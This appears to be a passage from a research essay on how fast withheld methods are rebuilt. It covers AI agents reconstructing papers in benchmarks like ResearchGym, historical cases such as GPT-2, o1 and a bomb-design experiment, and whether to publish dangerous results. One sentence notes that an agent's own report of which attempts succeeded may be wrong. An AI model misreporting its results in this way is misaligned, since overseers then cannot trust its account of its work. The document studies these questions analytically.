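Of the system's tools, running the program helped most. But the feedback included how far each attempt fell short of the paper's reported results, so some of the benefit came from knowing those results. Leaving them out of a paper would make this tool less useful and also hide how good the method is.

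The system also relied heavily on public code. In recommendation and time series, it reused or adapted more than 70% of its first draft from related papers, and it could learn common practice from 191 earlier papers. It would have much less to work with in a field with little public code.

### Social-science results without the code or the answers

Kohler and colleagues tested agents that could not see the original results. They used 48 papers in economics and political science whose results other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. Each agent received the data, a description of the methods and tables with the numbers blanked out, but could not see the paper itself.

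The best agent used GPT-5.4. Its coefficients, which measure how strongly one thing is associated with another, had the same sign as the originals 91% of the time. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right 68% of the time. More than 80% of its coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval. These figures count only the coefficients it produced, which were 86% of those requested. Near-exact reproduction was much rarer, and no agent earned the top grade, for values within about 2% of the original, on more than about a fifth of the papers.

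This is far better than the results in RECLAIM, but the task was easier. The agents had the original data, mostly needed standard statistics, and didn't have to train a large model. Getting the sign right is also a looser standard than matching a score.

When the results differed, the most common cause was a gap or mistake in the paper's description of its methods, according to an AI analysis of the errors. Human checkers agreed with the AI on 33 of the 49 causes they reviewed. In one paper, the data coded Democrats as 200, but the text did not say so. One agent guessed 100 and another guessed 200. Both programs ran, so neither agent could tell whether its guess was right.

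A rebuilder could look for such gaps by running an agent several times and comparing the results. When Kohler and colleagues did this, a quarter to a third of the comparisons showed a substantial difference, of more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. Disagreement between runs may show which detail needs checking, but it does not reveal the right answer. This method will also miss a wrong guess that every run makes.

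### Starting from the problem alone

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an agent can rebuild a method from a bare result, and it gives the agent no description of the method. It took five well-regarded papers from 2025 conferences and removed each paper's method, but kept the data, the scoring program and the older methods that the paper had tried to beat. It also hid the paper's score, so the agent did not know how much improvement was possible.

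An agent using GPT-5 beat the older methods in only one of 15 attempts. In that attempt, which involved explaining a model's predictions from time series, it scored 0.589, above the paper's 0.463. An agent can therefore match a withheld method's result without rediscovering the method, but this one seldom found a method that worked.

The researchers also gave the agent a high-level description of the authors' central idea, without code or hyperparameters. The table shows the agent's score on the main part of each task as a fraction of the authors' score, so 1.00 means the agent matched the authors.

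| Task | No description, average of three attempts | No description, best of three | With description, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Matching pictures with text | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | No valid result |
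| Reusing past experience in reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

The description clearly helped with the materials-science task, but even there the agent did not beat the older methods. In the reinforcement-learning task, the agent's plan followed the description and called for a model that would generate artificial experience to learn from, but the agent's version never generated any. Garikaparthi and colleagues concluded that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than thinking of one. The agent made only one attempt per task, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

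A more capable agent may need the description less. GPT-5.2-Codex, with no description but twice the time and budget, averaged 0.62 across the five tasks, while GPT-5 with the description averaged 0.53. The extra budget probably does not explain the difference, because GPT-5 did no better when the researchers gave it more time and money. All these models are older than the ones in Qwen's table, so current agents would probably do better.

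### What agents can fill in cheaply

An attempt in RECLAIM cost about $12, including computing. For about that much, an agent can often replace routine code and fill in conventions found in other people's programs. It can also correct many wrong guesses about settings if the program runs quickly and there is a published figure to compare with. Agents do especially well when a program can score every attempt automatically, as in the ECDSA.Fail contest. An author who withholds the code but releases a scoring program may therefore help a rebuilder considerably.

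Agents are less useful when a wrong guess produces no visible error, as with the code for Democrats, or when the missing detail is the central idea. Repeating the attempt is cheap but may not solve either problem. Across all four agents, about 10% of attempts at papers without code succeeded (13 of 132). If every attempt had an independent 10% chance, ten attempts would cost about $120 and have a 65% chance of at least one success. But attempts by the same agent tend to be similar. In more than 20 runs of ResearchGym's task on learning new categories, the agent always proposed a variation on the same approach, although the instructions left the choice open. The rebuilder also has to check which attempts succeeded, because the agent's own report may be wrong.

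We can learn little from these tests about withheld data, because the researchers either supplied the data or mostly chose papers that used public datasets. The tests also exclude methods that need a lot of computing power. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, training GPT-3 would take more than 2,000 times the largest computing allowance in RECLAIM. An agent could write much of the code for such a run, but the person rebuilding the method would still have to get the chips.

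## Which omissions caused delay, and for whom

OpenAI published far more about how it built GPT-3 than o1, yet DeepSeek matched o1 in four months, while Meta took 23 months to replicate GPT-3. In most of the cases, the delay depended more on whether the rebuilders already had a substitute for the missing information than on how much the publication left out. The table lists the cases from shortest delay to longest.

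| Case | Disclosed | Withheld | Who rebuilt it | Delay | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Search method, a few patched flaws | The model, details of nearly all the flaws | Two security companies, using public models | Two to seven days | Found some of the disclosed flaws when told where to look |
| Google's quantum circuits (2026) | Size of the circuits, with a proof | The circuits | One researcher at Inria | Two months | Slightly better overall |
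| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Paper with pseudocode, restricted website | Code, weights | Baidu | Just under four months | Comparable for common molecules |
| o1 (2024) | Scores, two graphs, a few sentences on training | Training method, data, weights, raw reasoning | DeepSeek | Four months | Equal in mathematics, weaker on facts |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Outline, scores, a small version | Large weights, training code, data | Two master's students and colleagues | Six months | Similar on most tests |
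| AlphaFold2 (2020) | Half-hour talk, slides | Code, weights, details of the network | A university laboratory | Six and a half months | Clearly below the original |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Detailed paper with hyperparameters | Weights, training code, data | Meta | 23 months | Comparable |
| Bomb design (1964–67) | That bombs work, open physics literature | Weapon designs | Three young physicists | Three years, mostly part-time | Credible on paper, never built |
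| Google's chip placement (2021) | Detailed paper, later some code | Training data, some code | A university group | No published reproduction after four years | Worse than an older method |
| TEA laser (1970) | News item, short articles | Practical details | British laboratories, with help | Nobody known to have succeeded from documents alone by 1974 | Working lasers, after visits and calls |

The bomb figure is the length of an experiment, not a true delay, because several countries already had bombs. The prompt that Fang and colleagues withheld is left out because nobody knows how long others took to write one as good.

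### Ranking the omissions

For a capable team that has seen the announcement, the longest delays come from missing hands-on skill, followed by computing power, private data, the core idea, and finally exact settings and code. This ranking is a judgment from ten cases, and private data and the core idea could easily swap places. The location of a software flaw does not fit in this ranking.

A lack of hands-on skill delays people because documents can't teach it and a failed attempt may not show what went wrong. This matters most for physical devices. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) that the Livermore designers never had to build their bomb. In software, the code already contains much of this skill, so withholding it causes a similar but milder delay.

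Withheld weights force a rebuilder to pay for the training again. No amount of cleverness with the paper removes that cost, but waiting does. If the cost keeps falling 2.5-fold a year, as GPT-2's did, the wait until a team can afford a model is

years = log(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ log(2.5)

A team with a tenth of the money waits about two and a half years, and one with a hundredth waits about five. A team that can borrow the hardware does not have to wait, as both groups that rebuilt GPT-2 found.

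Missing data delayed the people rebuilding GPT-3 by only weeks, because they could collect similar text from the web. The chip-placement group had nowhere to get 20 modern chip blocks, though missing data may have mattered less in that case than it appears, since the method itself may have been weaker than reported. Gaps in the data can also be hard to notice. Seven years after GPT-2, Thomas was still trying to explain why OpenAI's weights performed better than his own, and he mainly suspected the amount of training data. OpenAI seems to have used much more than people now consider optimal for a model of that size.

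Without the core idea, a team has to search among rival approaches, as the people who tried to reproduce o1 with tree search did. Experts still needed only two to four months to reconstruct the quantum circuits and o1, and much of what they needed for both was already in print. The core idea matters more when experts think the goal is impossible. Collins reports that the Canadians built the first TEA laser despite written and verbal assurances that the principle could not work. Even the two laboratories that came close to matching the Canadians' more advanced version had apparently not thought of the simpler one.

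Leaving out exact settings and code usually delays a strong team by weeks and a weaker one by months. Some of the delay comes from the number of combinations of settings to try, and some comes from single bad settings that make a sound method look like a failure.

An attacker may have everything needed to exploit a software flaw except its location. If researchers withhold the location, the attacker has to repeat the whole search for the flaw. This protection now lasts roughly until attackers can use a model as good as Mythos Preview. The location may be only a file name, so withholding it still gives the most protection for the amount of text omitted.

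### Published targets and cheap trials

All these delays are shorter when a team can run trials quickly and check them against a published result. Suppose a missing setting has 50 possible values and a team tries them in random order. With a published result to check each attempt against, it finds the right value after 25.5 attempts on average. If it has no such result and wrongly rejects the right value half the time, it must sometimes go through the list again, and the average rises to 75.5 attempts.

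| | Each attempt takes three weeks | Each attempt takes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| With a target | 18 months | About a day |
| Without a target | More than four years | About three days |

The target saves two-thirds of the time in either column, but the speed of the trials matters far more.

Authors can withhold the figure that someone reconstructing their method would aim for, but defenders often need it. Google could hardly have warned Bitcoin's developers without saying how small a quantum computer might be able to break Bitcoin's cryptography. For a software flaw, publishing a figure gives an attacker little help, because the attacker can see whether the exploit works. Small trial runs can also mislead someone reconstructing a method, as they could have with DeepSeek's training method.

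### Why the delays may mislead

People often publish only the rebuilds that work. Collins learned of several failed lasers only by interviewing people. Edward Raff also recorded failures, which made up more than a third of the 255 attempts. Secret successes, such as the unpublished copies of GPT-2, bias the record in the other direction.

Most of the people who rebuilt withheld work were also much more skilled than those whom withholding is meant to stop. DeepSeek, Meta and David Baker's laboratory were among the best-prepared teams in the world for their projects. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 come closest to being an exception, but Google lent them the hardware.

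Ovadya and Whittlestone describe how the hazard depends on the skill of the people who might cause harm. Ready-to-use software helps people with almost no technical ability, including those who cause harm for fun. Models, data and code help people who have some ability but no access to good researchers. Publicity about a harmful use helps people who had not thought of it. Their example of ready-to-use software is artificial face generation. Researchers could generate good faces for well over a year before websites let anybody do so. People who set up fake accounts had often used photographs of real people, which a reverse image search can trace, but the search can't trace a generated face because there is no original photograph to find.

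An unskilled misuser may therefore have to wait for an expert to rebuild the method and then for someone to make it easy to use. For GPT-2, AlphaFold 3 and o1, honest experts did much of this work by releasing their own versions. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this widening of access an access ratchet, because people generally cannot undo it. Experts would presumably be slower to release a method whose only use was to cause harm, so these cases may understate how long withholding such a method would delay unskilled misusers.

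The delays may also look short because rivals were already close before the announcement. DeepSeek had published its training algorithm before o1 appeared, and Schrottenloher had just designed a circuit for the same attack. Less prepared researchers would have taken longer. Partnership on AI's *When is it appropriate to publish high-stakes AI research?* argues that because close rivals are likely, a decision not to publish may delay similar work by only a few months or years.

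Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should disregard the prospect that another laboratory soon will. If every laboratory publishes for that reason, none of them has asked whether it is good for all of them to publish. They suggest asking which decision the whole field should make. That is sensible advice for people writing a field's rules, but less helpful to a laboratory whose competitors have already decided to publish.

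### When a delay is worth having

A delay is useful if defenders can act during it. Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. How much it helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. For defenders, it also matters whether a fix exists and how easily everyone can adopt it.

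How much publishing a dangerous result helps defenders varies by field. A patch fully removes a software flaw, often takes only weeks to write, and spreads through automatic updates. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would not help anyone build a bomb shelter.

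Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI misuse, like the flaws in locks, was harder to fix than software flaws because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice over the phone, and people cannot easily stop recognising each other by voice. Software that detects fakes helps only partly. Grover's developers found that the fake news articles that got past their detector were harder to catch afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases. They did not count the other benefits of open science, which could outweigh the harm.

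Shevlane and Dafoe also objected that the GPT-2 debate had borrowed its assumptions from computer security, a comparison they thought made openness look too safe. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped rebuild the model, had criticised OpenAI's months of delay by pointing out that security researchers often wait only about a month. EFF, an American digital-rights group, thought the comparison made secrecy look too respectable. It told OpenAI to stop using "responsible disclosure", the security researchers' term, to justify withholding research.

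Even for software, the comparison is weaker than it was in 2020, because developers have fallen behind in fixing the flaws that AI finds, and a model can turn a patch into an exploit within hours.

Suppose criminals can steal $100 million as soon as they learn a method, and defenders protect the money at a steady rate from the day of the announcement. Withholding the details gives the defenders two months. The amount saved is

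$100 million × (length of delay ÷ time to protect everything), up to $100 million

If the defenders need one month, they finish before the criminals start, and the delay saves all $100 million. If they need five years, they have done only two months of a 60-month job when the criminals start, and the delay saves about $3.3 million. Bitcoin's developers would be in roughly the second situation if a suitable quantum computer already existed.

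When harm accumulates over time, delay can help even if no fix ever arrives. Delaying a new kind of telephone fraud by two months, for example, prevents two months of fraud. This assumes that defenders do not need the withheld details. If they cannot start work until the details come out two months later, the delay saves nothing, whether or not the harm accumulates.

### Choosing what to release, when and to whom

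Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted options between fully open and fully closed research. They list choices for what researchers release, from a working system to a bare concept, and for who receives it. Access might go to anyone who asks and passes a check, to people an auditor has approved, or to members of an informal, trusted group. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought AI researchers needed better ways to vet requests, because at the time researchers often just searched Google for the applicant's name.

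Researchers can time the release of withheld methods according to what a delay would achieve. They can set a fixed date to give defenders time, or review the decision at intervals, such as every two months. They can also wait for an event, such as someone else replicating the work. Under that last rule, Google would have released its quantum circuits in June 2026, when keeping them secret no longer had much effect.

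Ovadya and Whittlestone also described how such plans could fail. Two papers that look harmless separately may be dangerous together, which is close to what happened with the circuits. Research can become dangerous so gradually that nobody knows where to draw a line. Some laboratories may ignore an agreement and gain an advantage over those that keep it. Ovadya and Whittlestone did not claim that any option was known to work, and they noted that researchers disagree about whether slowing a release helps.

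The more recent *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) puts greater weight on speed, warning that AI systems that produce new knowledge quickly could spread dangerous information before anyone can contain it. It favours a range of controlled forms of access, but accepts that restrictions concentrate power and that wider access to AI agents might speed up the search for countermeasures.

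### Withhold the details, publish everything, or say nothing

The best argument for withholding only the details is that it warns defenders while holding back people who could use a finished tool but not build one. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) takes this approach, omitting some operational details. The researchers also briefed several Canadian government bodies, and they plan to release their test environment and explain how they contained the worms.

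In Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, the computer scientist Sam Bowman called OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" because it slowed researchers down without much long-term gain in safety. Withholding details also makes outside checking harder. Two days after Google announced its quantum circuits, someone asked a cryptography mailing list, in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), whether anybody independent had reviewed them. The writer usually doubted attacks with withheld details, but noted that this paper had reputable names on it. Reputation is a poor substitute for independent review, and relying on it favours large laboratories.

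Readers also cannot tell whether researchers withheld material out of caution or for convenience. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveyed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. In 43% of them, the researchers released no code and did not give security as the reason. Navaie proposes that a committee decide what to withhold, with a named outside reviewer for the more serious claims. A public log would record the kinds of material withheld, who approved the decision and when they will reconsider it. Navaie warns that without such rules, the exception for dangerous information could become a cover for "selective opacity". The log would make the decision easier to challenge, but it would not let outsiders test the result.

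Full publication allows the most thorough checking. Cheng and colleagues argue that the missing code and data behind Google's chip-placement paper slowed progress in their field, and a full release would probably have settled much of the dispute years earlier. Supporters of full publication also cite the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) defends the broader idea but grants that hiding a design can help to protect it. Kerckhoffs was writing about systems that their owners could redesign, so his principle is less useful when the target of an attack cannot be replaced, as with a person's voice.

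Full publication can't be undone, but an author who withholds a method can still release it later, so uncertainty about the harm is a reason to wait. Gidney nevertheless favours publishing quantum attacks openly, after seeing how briefly a withheld method stayed secret.

Complete secrecy avoids showing rivals that a result is possible, or giving them a target or a reason to look. It kept the Canadian laser ahead for two years. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of highly capable AI, stopped publishing most of its work for fear of helping others build an uncontrolled superintelligent machine, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). Governments can also impose secrecy by law. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites an American law that classifies nuclear weapon designs by default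 and another that lets the government block sensitive patents. It suggests that AI researchers doing high-risk work should submit their results for review before publication.

Silence hinders outside checking most, because outsiders do not know there is anything to check. Defenders may not start work that will take them five years. Mistakes can also go uncorrected within a small group, and other researchers may waste time on the same problem.

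Biology already has some of these difficulties. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers measuring how much AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons risk breaking treaties or security laws, so they often test harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Much of the relevant government data is also classified. The report says this lack of evidence adds to already substantial uncertainty about the size of the risk.
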